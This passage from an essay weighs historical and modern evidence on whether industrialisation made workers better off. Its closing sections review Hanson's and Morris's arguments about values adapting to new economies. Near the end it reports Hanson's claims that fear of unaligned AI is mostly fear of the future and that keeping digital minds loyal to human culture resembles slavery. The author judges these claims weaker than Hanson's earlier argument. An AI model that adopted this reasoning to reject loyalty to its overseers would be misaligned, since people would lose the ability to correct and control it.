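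The records for bootmaking are better. *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond, 2024) uses census entries for 180 million people to follow the English trade as it mechanised. About 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared, mostly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire. Established bootmakers rarely lost their place in the trade, but young men stopped entering it. On this account, machines that spread slowly mainly harm the next generation, which has to look elsewhere for work. But staying in a trade doesn't prove that someone escaped harm, since most handloom weavers also stayed while their pay collapsed.

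From 1861, a machine for stitching soles let less skilled workers replace shoemakers in the United States. Cockriel (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*, compared shoemakers with other workers in counties more and less exposed to competition from the machine. In the most exposed tenth of counties, shoemakers were 23 percentage points more likely to leave the trade within ten years than in the least exposed tenth. Those who still owned enough property to be recorded had 16% less of it.

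Their children were also worse off. They got less schooling and moved into lower-paid work, and some of the effect lasted until 1900. Cockriel estimates from their job choices that children in the most exposed counties lost the equivalent of up to 2.5 years' wages, slightly more than their fathers did. The new jobs in the shoe industry tended to go to people from poorer and less literate families, for whom factory work was an opportunity.

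## What British workers wrote about their own lives

Petitions and threatening letters record the anger of workers who were losing their trades to machines. Most British workers had other jobs, and several hundred of them later wrote their life stories. In the 1980s the historians John Burnett, David Vincent and David Mayall listed more than a thousand such documents, from published books to notebooks of a few pages. They are the closest thing to direct testimony from the generations who lived through the transition.

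Griffin's *Liberty's Dawn* (2013) uses about 350 workers' autobiographies to argue that industrialisation brought many workers higher incomes and new freedom. Humphries's *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* (2010) uses more than 600, all by men, and finds that more children went to work, and at younger ages, between 1790 and 1850. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Griffin also calls early industrial Britain a "disaster" for children, according to a review of her book on The Victorian Web.

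### Steadier work and more freedom

The biggest change in these accounts was the amount of work available. Griffin (2013), in *Working class autobiography in the industrial revolution*, describes villages where labourers had work for only part of the year. Their poverty also hurt skilled men, because a shoemaker whose neighbours couldn't afford shoes had to look for farm work. The industrial districts had work in mills and mines, but also in building, carting, weighing goods and baking for people who had wages to spend.

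Sixty more days of paid work a year could be what a labourer wanted if he had spent his winters idle and hungry, but they were a loss for a weaver who used to take Mondays off. Voth's figures, which cover few farm workers, mostly describe people who already had regular work.

John Lincoln, born in 1777, minded horses, dug wells, ploughed and worked as a footman in East Anglia as a young man. In 1807 a friend wrote that he had found a job at the Royal Arsenal in Woolwich, near London, and Lincoln followed him at once. *Writing about Life Writing* (Griffin, 2022) quotes his verdict that "the work was very Light and the pay very good", and at one point he earned 38 shillings a week. But the arsenal laid him off after the peace of 1814. He went home to Norfolk, tried Woolwich again without success, and settled down as a farm labourer with a small allowance from the parish. After the bad harvest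 of 1816 he and his wife pawned their furniture for bread, and two of their children died of measles.

Lincoln is a valuable witness because he knew both kinds of work as an adult and wanted to go back to the town. His good wages came from a war, though, so they are weak evidence about factory work. He wrote little about his poverty in his memoir, which is mainly about his religious conversion and the services he held in his cottage. Griffin concludes that he did not see himself as a victim. That seems right, but a man who has been poor all his life may have stopped expecting anything better, a problem known as adaptive preference.

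Other writers valued the independence they found in the towns. A man could choose his church, go to a night school, join a union, and drink without his employer hearing about it. If he fell out with one master he could find another, whereas a village might have only a handful of employers. William Aitken called his fellow Chartists in Manchester, who campaigned for the vote, the "sons of freedom".

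Griffin also finds that courtship changed. Before about 1790 couples tended to save up and marry in their late twenties. Later writers married sooner and worried less about their parents' consent. Four men broke off their apprenticeships to marry, confident that they would find work. The writer William Hanson's daughter, who had earned wages since her early teens, married against his wishes around 1840.

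This freedom was riskier for women. Sally Marcroft, an orphan, became pregnant by a weaver whose father forbade the marriage. Griffin presents her as able to choose to raise children without a husband. In *Through the Mill*, a review of Griffin's book, Humphries replies that Marcroft did not choose this. She went into the workhouse after her second child, later supported herself as a skilled weaver, and died in a poorhouse at forty. Humphries's reading fits the facts better, because Marcroft had wanted to marry the father. She could earn her own living for a time, but the father's family could still abandon her.

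### Children at work

Mills hired children to join broken threads and change bobbins, and old handicrafts such as pin making, saddlery and lace also took on more of them as masters split the work into simple steps. Children in industrial districts started work younger than children in farming areas. Children without fathers, or whose fathers earned little, also started young. Robert Collyer was working thirteen hours a day in a mill by age eight.

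Benjamin Shaw, a skilled mechanic in the cotton town of Preston, blamed mill noise for the deafness of two of his daughters. His younger brother Joseph had died after a machine caught him. By 1836 Shaw had lost a leg and buried his wife and four of his children. Humphries thinks Shaw's life was more typical than the successes in Griffin's book, and sums it up with the phrase "wrought hard – lived poor & died without much attention". J. R. Clynes, a mill worker who became a Labour politician, remembered that a man who had been "through the mill" as a child looked "shrunken and white-faced", though he was writing about 1890.

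Griffin argues that fathers who were earning more still sent their children to work so young because it was the custom. Poor children had always worked when there was work for them, and now there was much more of it. In *Childhood and child labour in the British industrial revolution* (2012), Humphries describes a new, self-sustaining situation in which machines made children more useful to employers, cheap child workers held down men's pay, and families then needed what their children earned.

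Household budgets from the 1830s and 1840s give some support to both. Griffin (2018), in *Diets, Hunger and Living Standards during the British Industrial Revolution*, compared the families of farm workers, miners and factory workers:

| Weekly averages | Farm | Mine | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's wage | 10s | 16s | 18s 6d |
| Family income | 11s 6d | 29s | 33s |
| Food spending per person | 18d | 35d | 37d |
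| of which bread | 12d | 12d | 12d |

Children earned about 40% of the income of industrial families. Without their pay, the average factory family would have had about 20 shillings, still twice what a farm family had without its children's pay. Most factory fathers in these surveys were therefore not sending children out to work to keep them from starving, which supports Griffin's account. But incomes varied widely. Some men in the mining districts earned no more than farm labourers, and the budgets do not include the weavers, whose pay had collapsed. Humphries's account is more convincing for such families.

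When factory laws forced employers to dismiss under-age workers, children from needy families were dismayed that they could no longer help but also grateful for the rest, according to Humphries's column for VoxEU. Some later believed that the law had saved them from physical collapse.

### Hunger and fathers' wages

The budgets seem to show that industrial families lived much better than farm families. After buying bread, a farm family had sixpence a week per person for all other food, while miners and factory workers had about two shillings. Farm workers' diets had not improved since the 1790s. Griffin expected the autobiographies to confirm this, so she searched 341 of them for memories of going hungry before 1850.

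| Family's livelihood | Writers | Recalled hunger | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic industry, mostly handloom weaving | 52 | 46% | Low pay, machines, loss of the father |
| Farm work | 109 | 42% | Low pay, dear bread, loss of a parent |
| Trades without machines | 106 | 31% | A mixture of low pay, loss of a parent and fathers who did not provide |
| Factories and mines | 77 | 18% | Fathers who did not provide |

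Hunger was less than half as common in industrial families as in farm families, as the budgets had suggested. Farm families nearly always went hungry because they were short of money. James Nye, one of eleven children of a Sussex labourer, rarely got more than "half a bellyful". In the industrial families, unemployment or the death of a parent caused only three of the fifteen cases. Drinking, usually the father's, caused seven, and most of the other five came from such things as desertion or prison. Without those twelve cases, about 4% of the industrial writers would have recalled hunger.

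A farm labourer who kept much of his pay for himself would have starved his family, and Griffin thinks strong social pressure stopped most men from doing so. Higher wages weakened that pressure. On the average figures, a factory worker could spend eight shillings a week on drink and still leave his family as much as a farm labourer earned. His wife and children might eat no better than a labourer's family, although wage statistics would show a gain of 85%.

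Griffin writes in *Inequality needs to be put at the heart of our understanding* that this changed her mind about the budgets. The gentlemen who collected them had assumed that husbands handed over all their wages, so the figures exaggerated how well industrial families ate. Judith Flanders, reviewing Griffin's later book *Bread Winner*, explains that wages reached people who did not earn them only through the family. When the family failed, wives and children had little other support.

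The percentages are minimums, because some writers who went hungry may not have mentioned it. Drinking may also be overrepresented. Two of the seven cases come from the *Autobiography of Charles Bent, a Reclaimed Drunkard* and the *Heart-Rending Confession of George Allen*. Books like these sold because their authors had behaved badly, and farm labourers who drank may have left fewer of them. But fathers who did not provide also caused six of the cases of hungry children in the skilled trades, where men were fairly well paid too. That makes Griffin's explanation more plausible, though it still rests on fewer than twenty families.

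Only 17 of the 341 writers were women. Five of them (29%) recalled going hungry as adults, compared with 6% of the men. Seventeen women are too few to give a reliable rate, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Few women wrote autobiographies until about a century after the Industrial Revolution. Griffin surveyed about 1,000 autobiographies, including these later ones by women, and found that industrial growth had improved the position of working men, but that women's view of the change was "far more ambivalent".

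### Who wrote, and when

People who write their life stories are unusual in any period. Another review, Reason's *Voices of the Industrial Revolution*, reports that between a third and a half of Griffin's writers had risen above the position they were born into. Humphries lists some of their titles, including *From Workhouse to Lord Mayor* and *How I Got On*. Many readers bought such books for the success at the end, and a man looking back from a comfortable old age may remember his early struggles as steps towards success. In a review of *Liberty's Dawn*, the historian Pat Hudson (2013) thinks the writers are too unrepresentative to overturn the gloomier view of living standards before the 1840s.

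Griffin replies that Sunday schools and night schools made writing possible even for the very poor. John Hemmingway, who entered a Manchester mill at eight, ended his life in a cellar, living on parish relief after he and his wife had sold their wedding rings. Will Thorne, whose memoir opens Humphries's book, could not read or write until he was an adult. So the sample includes people who never prospered, but nobody knows how many it should include.

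The bias weakens the claim that most men gained, because the men who gained were more likely to write, but it strengthens the evidence on child labour. Children who died young or whose health broke down wrote nothing, so those who did write were probably the lucky ones. Some writers had reasons to stress hardship, such as Thorne, who wrote partly to explain why he was a socialist. But Humphries's evidence rests on facts such as the age at which a boy started work, and a writer's politics would seldom change how he reported them.

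Griffin's evidence for comparing farm and factory is limited because only 12 of the rural-born writers remained farm workers. The rest had left, and people who leave a place tend to be those who liked it least, so labourers who were content in their villages are almost absent from the record. The writers' memories of hunger are harder to dismiss than their opinions, but hungrier children may also have been more likely to leave.

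The memoirs also don't show much about life before industry. Few working people wrote autobiographies before the middle of the eighteenth century, and only 80 of the writers in the hunger study were born before 1791. When the writers compare the old economy with the new, they are mostly comparing a village with a town in the same decades. Workers established before industry, who could have compared 1750 with 1800, left very little writing. The writers also had many different jobs, so the freedom they describe may have come as much from growing towns and trade as from machines.

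### Moving to the towns

Griffin points out that young people poured into the towns and that few of the writers went back. Many of them knew roughly what to expect. Lincoln, for example, left because a friend already working at Woolwich had written to him. Migration through friends and relatives is better evidence of preference than migration without such information. Wages help explain the moves, since a factory worker in the budgets earned almost twice as much as a farm labourer. Men took the higher wages even though the big towns were much deadlier.

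It is harder to judge how few migrants went back to the countryside. People who tried the town, failed and returned to farm work, as Lincoln did, were the least likely to write a memoir. Some returned because they had no choice, since parishes could send migrants who needed poor relief back to the place where they had a legal right to it. The growth of the towns shows that more people came than left, but the memoirs cannot show how many regretted moving.

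The migrants were leaving a countryside where threshing machines had taken men's winter work and the spinning that had once employed their wives was gone. Enclosure, which turned common land and open fields into private farms, had removed other ways of getting by. Families with the right to graze a cow on the common had milk even when there was no work. In more than 200 rural budgets, only three families kept a cow. About a fifth kept a pig, which would have supplied less than an ounce of meat per person a week, averaged over the whole rural population.

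Historians disagree about how much enclosure was to blame. Leigh Shaw-Taylor argues that few labourers kept cows on the commons even before enclosure, so most had little to lose. Humphries argues that the commons mattered a great deal to women and children, who gathered fuel and food there. Both could be right if families without cows still lost firewood and gleanings. Either way, someone leaving a village in 1830 was choosing between a town and a countryside that offered fewer ways to make a living than it had in his grandparents' time.

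Even so, conditions in the countryside do not seem to have been getting much worse when most of these people left. Farm families spent about three-quarters of their income on food in the 1790s and again in the 1840s. The 1790s had bad harvests, so the comparison starts from a low point, but it suggests that most migrants in those fifty years left for higher pay more than to escape a collapse. Young men's choice to move is fairly good evidence that the town was better by their own standards. Wives and children often had little say in the move and suffered more from it.

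### Reading the national mood from books

Psychologists and economists have tried to avoid the problem of who wrote memoirs by using books of every kind. Hills, Proto and Sgroi (2015), in *Historical Analysis of National Subjective Wellbeing Using Millions of Digitized Books*, and in an extended version from 2019, estimated how happy four countries were in each year from 1820 to 2009. They started from lists of words that volunteers had rated from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant). The English list has almost 14,000 words. They then counted how often each word appeared in the books that Google had scanned for each year:

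index for a year = sum of (rating of each word × its share of all the rated words)

"Able" scores 6.64 and "abandon" scores 2.84. A text that used "able" three times, "abandon" once, and no other rated words would score 5.69.

The British index was higher in the nineteenth century than in most of the twentieth and fell during the world wars, but it moved by only about a tenth of a point across the whole period. Surveys are available for comparison from 1973 onwards, and their correlation with the index in Britain is about 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match. The index therefore partly reflects how people feel, at least in recent decades.

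The index of national mood based on words in published books helps very little with the Industrial Revolution. It begins in 1820, sixty years after the conventional starting date, so it can't show how mood changed from before industrialization. It also leaves out unpublished writing such as Lincoln's notebook. Present-day volunteers rated the words, some of which have changed meaning since the books were printed. Early in the century publishers sold mainly to the well-off, but later they reached a much wider public, and novelists began to write about slums and workhouses. Printed words could therefore have become gloomier while most people's lives improved.

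Hills and his colleagues warn against using the index for long-term comparisons. One reason, Hills writes in *Our unfolding happiness*, is that writers in different periods "were not the same kind of people". He and his colleagues instead compare countries in the same year, which cannot show whether a mill worker in 1850 was happier than her grandmother. Even British sources from the same years agree only moderately. An index built from newspapers and periodicals published between 1820 and 1950 has a correlation of 0.46 with the one built from books.

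## Factory work and city migration in poorer countries since 1950

Researchers studying recent industrialisers can use a lottery to decide who gets a factory job, then interview the winners and losers a few years later. This gets them much closer to knowing how a migrant would have fared if he had stayed in his village, which the British memoirs can't show.

### Factory jobs by lottery in Ethiopia

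The economists Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon approached more than 300 Ethiopian firms and ended up with five that were about to hire workers in batches and would let a lottery choose them: a water bottler, a vegetable farm, a flower farm, a shoe factory and a garment factory. Between 2010 and 2013, the lottery gave some applicants a job offer, some a grant of about $300 with five days of business training, and some neither (Blattman and Dercon 2018, *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health*). *Occupational Choice in Early Industrializing Societies* (2016), the earlier and longer version of the study, reports 304, 285 and 358 people in these groups. Most applicants were women in their early twenties with about nine years of schooling, and two-thirds had not worked in the previous four weeks.

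The jobs took 45 to 50 hours a week and paid $1 to $1.50 a day. One in ten of those offered a job never turned up, another fifth quit within a month, and 77% had left by the end of the year. Few moved to another factory, and many left with no other work to go to.

These are the results after about a year. The first row gives the actual share of each group. In the other rows, the figures for the job and grant groups are the average of the group that got neither, plus the estimated effect:

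| | Neither | Job offer | Grant and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in a factory or on a commercial farm | 20% | 32% | 9% |
| Weekly earnings (birr) | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Serious difficulty with everyday tasks | 4% | 7% | 6% |
| Rating of own life, 0 to 10 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The job offer had no clear effect on earnings. Factories offered steadier hours than casual work or petty trade but paid about a quarter less per hour. People who got neither offer also quickly went from working 7.5 hours a week to 26. Many of them had probably applied during a bad spell that would have ended anyway. The grant raised earnings by a third, and the grant group rated their lives higher, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

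The damage to health is the most worrying result. Workers described fainting from chemical fumes, breathing problems and repetitive strain. The people offered jobs spent only about three extra months in industry that year, but they were 3.3 percentage points more likely to have serious difficulty with at least two everyday tasks, such as carrying water or walking two kilometres. The estimate is based on a couple of dozen people's reports of their own health, and the true effect could be anywhere from under half a point to six points. The grant group also reported slightly worse health, and the difference between the job and grant groups could be due to chance.

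Quitting is good evidence of how these workers judged the jobs by their own standards, because they had tried the work, could leave freely, and mostly did. Blattman and Dercon conclude that applicants used factory work as a safety net while they looked for something better, and that those with some capital preferred to work for themselves. The job was worth more to people with poor prospects elsewhere. Among the half of the sample with the lowest expected earnings, the offer nearly doubled weekly earnings from about 12 birr, though the margin of error for that gain just reaches zero.

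Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2022), in *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth*, found that almost all of these differences had disappeared after five years, when the three groups had nearly the same earnings, employment and health. Grant recipients had gradually given up their businesses. Only one in six people still worked in a factory, even among those who had won a job, and there was no sign that wages rose with time in the job. The health estimates are reassuring because they rule out all but a small lasting decline.

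A later trial had a similar outcome. Abebe, Buehren and Goldstein (2025), in *Do Factory Jobs Improve Welfare?*, followed 687 women seeking work in a new industrial park outside Addis Ababa, where foreign-owned firms made clothes and leather goods for export. A randomly chosen group got help with applying, including transport to the interview. Eight months later they were more likely to have work than the other women, and their incomes were nearly 30% higher. After four years most of the gains had disappeared, mainly because the other women had found work too.

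The first trial compares people with and without a job offer, and the second compares people with and without help applying. Both took place in a country where few people worked in industry. If factories hired a large share of young women, wages outside the factories might also rise, and parents might plan differently for their daughters. A lottery among a few hundred applicants can't detect either effect.

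### Girls who grew up near garment factories

Bangladesh offers better evidence on these wider effects. Its garment industry employed 40,000 people in 1983 and about 4 million three decades later, roughly 80% of them women. Heath and Mobarak (2015), in *Manufacturing growth and the lives of Bangladeshi women*, estimate that 15% of women aged 16 to 30 worked in it. They surveyed 1,395 households in 60 villages, 44 of them within commuting distance of garment factories. The factories opened at different times, so girls in these villages grew up with different amounts of exposure to them.

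Girls near factories married and had children later. Each year of exposure cut a girl's chance of marrying in a given year by about 0.048 percentage points. The average girl near a factory had 6.4 years of exposure, so

reduction = 6.4 × 0.048 ≈ 0.3 percentage points

Girls' yearly chance of marrying fell by 28% relative to the average of 1.1%, which is low because the calculation follows girls from birth. Their chance of a first birth fell by 29%. The delay in marriage was mostly between the ages of 12 and 18, and boys married no later than before.

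Girls with average exposure to garment factories also gained about 1.5 years of education relative to their brothers. Factories preferred workers who could read and do arithmetic, which gave parents a reason to keep young daughters in school. The gain also appeared in families where no mother or older sister had worked in a factory. But girls of 17 and 18 were slightly less likely to be in school, probably because they could already get the jobs.

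Families in the villages near factories may already have cared more about education, since men over fifty there had 3.5 years of schooling on average, compared with 1.9 years elsewhere. Comparing sisters with brothers removes much of this problem, and Heath and Mobarak found no sign that the trends were already diverging before the factories arrived. The schooling estimate is still less secure than the one for marriage. When they counted only people born by 1990, who had mostly finished their education, the schooling estimate shrank by a third and could be due to chance.

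Wedding dates and years of schooling can't show whether a girl wanted to wait to marry or her parents decided for her. Factory work could also be deadly. In April 2013, a building housing garment factories collapsed and killed 1,127 people. Calls for boycotts followed, and Heath and Mobarak argued in response that fewer garment jobs could hurt the women the boycotts were meant to protect. Their evidence supports this for girls who might otherwise have married at 14, but it doesn't show that safer factories would have hired fewer of them.

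### Better paid and less happy

By the early 2000s, more than 100 million people from Chinese villages were living in cities. *Great Expectations?* (Knight and Gunatilaka, 2010) used a 2002 national survey that asked people how happy they felt, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). The 1,930 migrants surveyed had settled in cities with their own households and had lived there for 7.5 years on average. Their mean score was 2.4, compared with 2.7 for villagers and 2.5 for established city residents.

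Migrants' higher incomes make their lower scores harder to explain. Migrant households had 2.4 times the income per person of rural ones. Among migrants, doubling income was associated with a score about 0.13 points higher, so the extra income should have put them about 0.16 points ahead of the villagers. They were 0.3 points behind, a difference of almost half a point that income doesn't explain.

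Some of the gap probably comes from how migrants lived. China's household registration system gave them worse access to jobs, housing, schools and health care than established residents had. Knight and Gunatilaka found that migrants were less happy if they had a child still in the village or had no heating. Unhappy people may also be more likely to leave home, expecting the city to make them happier.

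The other explanation is that aspirations rise after the move. At the same income, migrants were less happy in provinces where city people earned more, while average incomes in the province they came from made no difference. They seem to have begun comparing themselves with their richer new neighbours instead of their old ones.

The economist Richard Easterlin argues that this happens to people generally as their incomes grow. Suppose that

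happiness = 2.7 + 0.5 × ln(income ÷ income aspired to)

The aspirations and the formula in this example are invented, but the results roughly match the survey:

| | Income | Income aspired to | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living in the village | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Imagining the city before the move | 240 | 100 | 3.1 |
| Living in the city | 240 | 400 | 2.4 |
| Remembering the village after the move | 100 | 400 | 2.0 |

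Villagers expect to be happier in the city because they judge city pay by the aspirations they have in the village. After they move, their aspirations rise by more than their pay, and they are less happy than before. But they don't want to go back, because they now judge village life by city aspirations too.

This fits what the migrants told the interviewers. Asked where life was happier, 56% said the city, 41% saw no difference and 3% said the village. If they had to leave their city, more said they would move to another city (54%) than go home (39%).

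In this example, the migrant is better off in the city than in the village under any aspirations, as long as the same ones are applied to both places. The move is therefore a gain if judged by people's considered preferences, but a loss if judged by how they feel from day to day. The preferences may overstate the gain, though, because migrants who hated the city had already gone home and were not in the sample, and people who have uprooted their families have a reason to say that it was worth it.

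Rising aspirations can also hide gains over time. If they keep pace with income, a country can grow much richer without its people reporting that they are happier. This doesn't seem to happen everywhere. Karnofsky, drawing on the data site Our World in Data, notes that life satisfaction in Europe has risen since 1973.

Poor households in rural Bangladesh seem to dislike city work even when they earn money from it. In an experiment there, small payments encouraged families to send someone to find work elsewhere during the hungry season before the harvest, and the families who did so consumed more. Lagakos, Mobarak and Waugh (2023), in *The Welfare Effects of Encouraging Rural–Urban Migration*, built a model of these families' choices and concluded that the payments helped mainly by insuring vulnerable households against bad times, rather than by letting them make a profitable journey they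 couldn't otherwise afford.

In a 2018 version of the study, Lagakos and colleagues also estimate that people strongly dislike migrating, apart from what it costs in money, and confirm this by surveying the same families. Crowded lodgings and weeks away from family are likely reasons for the dislike, which depends on whether someone has migrated before. The average gain in welfare was about the same as from giving the families cash, so the move is worth less to them than the gap between city and village pay suggests, as it was for British workers who paid town rents.

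### Longer lives

The gains for later residents are much clearer in death rates than in reported happiness. The historian James Riley and the Gapminder foundation have pieced together world estimates for the period before 1950, and the United Nations covers the years since:

| | World life expectancy at birth | Children who died before five |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | about 29 | about 43% |
| 1900 | about 32 | about 36% |
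| 1950 | about 46 | about 22% |
| 2023 | 73 | 3.7% |

A mother of six in 1800 had about a one in thirty chance that all of her children would reach age five. At today's average death rates, the chance would be four in five. The figures for 1800 are rough because few countries kept records, but no plausible error would change the overall result. Parents in every society in this record wanted their children to live, so the fall in child deaths is probably the strongest evidence that later residents are better off by their own standards.

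About 60% of the increase in life expectancy came after 1950, and factory wages were not the main cause of it. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared countries' life expectancy with their income per person at different dates. People in richer countries lived longer at each date, but at the same real income, people also lived much longer in the 1960s than in the 1930s. Preston estimated that income growth accounted for only 10 to 25% of the world's gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. He credited most of the rest to better disease control, including vaccines, antibiotics and spraying against malarial mosquitoes.

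Later evidence mostly supports this. A 2024 study led by Andrew Shattock estimated that vaccines have saved 154 million lives since 1974 and account for 40% of the fall in the world's infant death rate. In China, life expectancy rose from 35–40 years in 1949 to about 65 in 1980, before the export factories opened and while most people were still poor farmers.

Researchers disagree about which public health measures did the most to reduce deaths. In 2005 David Cutler and Grant Miller credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in death rates in large American cities in the early twentieth century. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees re-examined the question with more cities and found that water treatment had contributed little.

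Preston's split also understates what industry did for health. Laboratories in industrial countries developed most of the new drugs and vaccines, factories made them cheaply, and taxes on a larger economy paid for clinics and sewers. But a poor country could get much of the benefit before industrialising, as China did. So longer lives in a country with factories are weak evidence that the factories were good for their workers.

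Karnofsky found large and consistent improvements in poverty, hunger, physical health and education over the past two centuries. But suicide rates are roughly where they were in 1950, and deaths from drug use have risen since 1990. He found no good long-run data on whether people like their jobs or find their lives meaningful.

### Industrialisation by force

The Soviet and Chinese governments tried to industrialise much faster, and the burden fell largely on peasants. From 1929 Soviet officials forced farmers into collective farms and took their grain to feed the growing towns and pay for foreign machinery. The famine of 1932 and 1933 killed five to eight million people, mostly in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and southern Russia.

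China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, moved millions of farm workers into steelmaking and construction while the state collected grain on the basis of inflated harvest reports. Estimates of famine deaths between 1959 and 1961 range from about 15 million to 45 million, and many scholars use a figure near 30 million. In 2015 the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared showed that rural areas that grew more food per person had higher death rates in those years, the reverse of the normal pattern. This suggests that the amount of grain officials took contributed more to the famine than low production did.

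In 2013 the economist Anton Cheremukhin and three colleagues compared Stalin's industrialisation with a continuation of the trends before the First World War. They estimated a loss of 24% of consumption between 1928 and 1940 and a gain of 16% after 1941. By this estimate, someone born in 1928 ended up about 1% worse off over a lifetime. The calculation leaves out the harm done by political repression. A peasant who was forty in 1928 would have lived through all of the early loss and, if he survived the famine and the war, would have had only a few years of the later gain.

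## The argument that incumbents' objections are a poor guide to a successor society

Weavers, foragers and peasants objected to changes that were already reaching them. Today's objections to a successor society are mostly about something that has not happened yet, which makes them harder to check. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people would dislike the next economic order however well its residents lived. He explains why in the opening chapters of *The Age of Em* (2016). As a list of premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

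1. Foraging, farming and industry rewarded different habits, and people's values largely adapted to the economy they lived in. Moral progress explains less of the change than most people think.
2. People in each era have felt that their ways were superior to those of earlier eras.
3. The next era will probably differ from ours as much as ours differs from farming, so we will find many of its residents' habits strange or wrong.
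4. We would therefore dislike an accurate description of that era whether or not its residents had good lives.
5. So our dislike is weak evidence that the era would be bad for them.

Hanson says that our descendants' behaviour will often seem wrong to us, but he mostly only implies that we should therefore discount our dislike. He doesn't conclude that the next era will be good, and he warns that well-adapted behaviour can be bad for the world as a whole. In a passage that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Hanson allows that readers who reject such a future may be staying true to their values, but he asks them first to look at it as a typical resident would.

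### A world of emulated minds

Hanson's example is a world of "ems", or emulations, which are computer models of individual people's brains, built by scanning each brain's cells and connections. If the model responds to signals as the original brain did, the em can talk, work and fall in love much as that person would. Ems are cheap to copy. An employer who finds one excellent programmer can make a million copies of her, so wages fall to roughly the cost of the hardware an em runs on.

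Most ems would be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work. A typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so the whole era might last a year or two but feel like millennia to the ems. Most biological humans would live far from the em cities, comfortably retired on their investments.

Hanson thinks most ems would find it good to be an em. They would work hard for at least half of their waking hours, but they would love their jobs and live in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger or illness. Many would be short-lived copies made for tasks of a few hours. Hanson expects ems to see ending such a copy as choosing not to remember an afternoon, not as a death.

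They would also remember plenty of leisure. In one scenario Alexander describes, an em takes a holiday every day, and every morning its employer makes a thousand copies, which work for 24 hours and then end. Each copy remembers a life of constant holiday, but there are a thousand days of work for every day of holiday. If an interviewer asked the copies about their lives so far, nearly all of them could truthfully describe a holiday. No survey of foragers or migrants involved so large a gap between the lives people reported and the lives they were living.

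### From emulations to AI descendants

In 2016 Hanson guessed that emulations would arrive before human-level AI, which now looks unlikely. After ChatGPT appeared, he applied the same reasoning to AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a spring 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that they have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, even our biological descendants will soon have values very unlike ours. He therefore sees the fear of "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people want, as mostly a fear of the future. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes part of this fear to prejudice against metal minds.

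By 2026 Hanson had another reason to welcome AI descendants, a problem he calls cultural drift. In Ivan's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he told a podcaster that in 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures living near the edge of survival, and that any culture adopting a harmful custom would dwindle until its neighbours absorbed it. Nation-building reduced these to one or two hundred cultures, and the world's elites now share something close to a single one, so harmful customs no longer die out. He sees falling birth rates as a symptom and expects innovation to stall for a long time once the population shrinks.

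His preferred remedy is competition among digital minds. *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* argues that large numbers of them living near subsistence would restore the pressure that weeds out bad customs, and that forcing them to stay loyal to human culture looks a lot like slavery. He admits in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that such minds could succumb to poverty, disease and war, as our ancestors did. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes people will let capitalism shape AI cultures and see AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic".

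I think this argument is weaker than the one in the book. The book's argument is about how residents would experience their lives. The newer posts recommend a future because its cultures would be good at surviving and spreading. Farming was good at that too, and it spread even where it left people sicker or with less leisure than foragers. One reader of the post about capitalism objected that the obvious way for AI cultures to adapt would be to cut humans out altogether.

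### Morris on energy and values

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris similarly argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that the way a society gets its energy limits which values can last. Foragers tended to reject political and economic hierarchy and to tolerate a fair amount of violence. Farming societies accepted kings, great inequality and the rule of men over women. Societies that burn fossil fuels dislike most of these hierarchies and tolerate very little violence. Morris roughly estimates that violence killed 10% of foragers and 5% of people in farming societies, and that it accounts for 0.7% of deaths today.

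Morris argues that each age gets the thought it needs because societies compete. A farming people that kept the forager dislike of chiefs might fail to organise irrigation or an army, and lose its land to a neighbour ruled by a god-king. An industrial country that kept a rigid hierarchy would waste the talent of most of its people and fall behind more equal countries.

The book also includes four replies. The classicist Richard Seaford treats the slogan as ideology, because the thought an age supposedly needs tends to be the thought that suits its rulers. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard separates the values people hold from the values that are right, and points out that people have to believe in their values to be guided by them. The historian Jonathan Spence asks what life in these societies was really like, which Morris's broad categories cannot capture. The novelist Margaret Atwood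 considers what would happen to our values if civilisation collapsed.

Seaford's reply matters most for judging transitions, because most of the evidence about what farming societies valued comes from people with power. Inscriptions and scriptures show what kings and priests wanted peasants to believe. Morris can answer that farming societies on different continents developed similar hierarchies, which would be surprising if ordinary people had never accepted them. But rulers could have maintained those hierarchies by force without ordinary people agreeing to them. Hanson himself told Ivan that empires took taxes and conscripts from peasants but mostly didn't care how they lived, so peasants may have shared few of the court's ideas.

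Where the dominated left records, they often disagreed with their rulers. In 1808 a Commons committee thought a minimum wage for weavers was wrong in principle, while the weavers, living in the same economy, thought it was fair. Morris's pattern may correctly describe which values win, but it is a much less reliable account of what most people believed.

### How far values follow conditions

Some values changed quickly in past transitions. Within a generation or so, British couples in industrial districts began to marry earlier and with less concern for their parents' consent. Ju/'hoan women who had always shared food learned to charge relatives full price for beer. These changes fit Hanson's premise that values adapt.

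Other values barely changed. People in all three economies wanted their children to live, and wanted enough food and some rest. Hadza women left husbands who bullied them, and men in Manchester were glad they could leave a bad master. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan similarly writes on the economics site Econlib that characters in Shakespeare and in ancient Roman histories make at least as much sense to him as modern ones.

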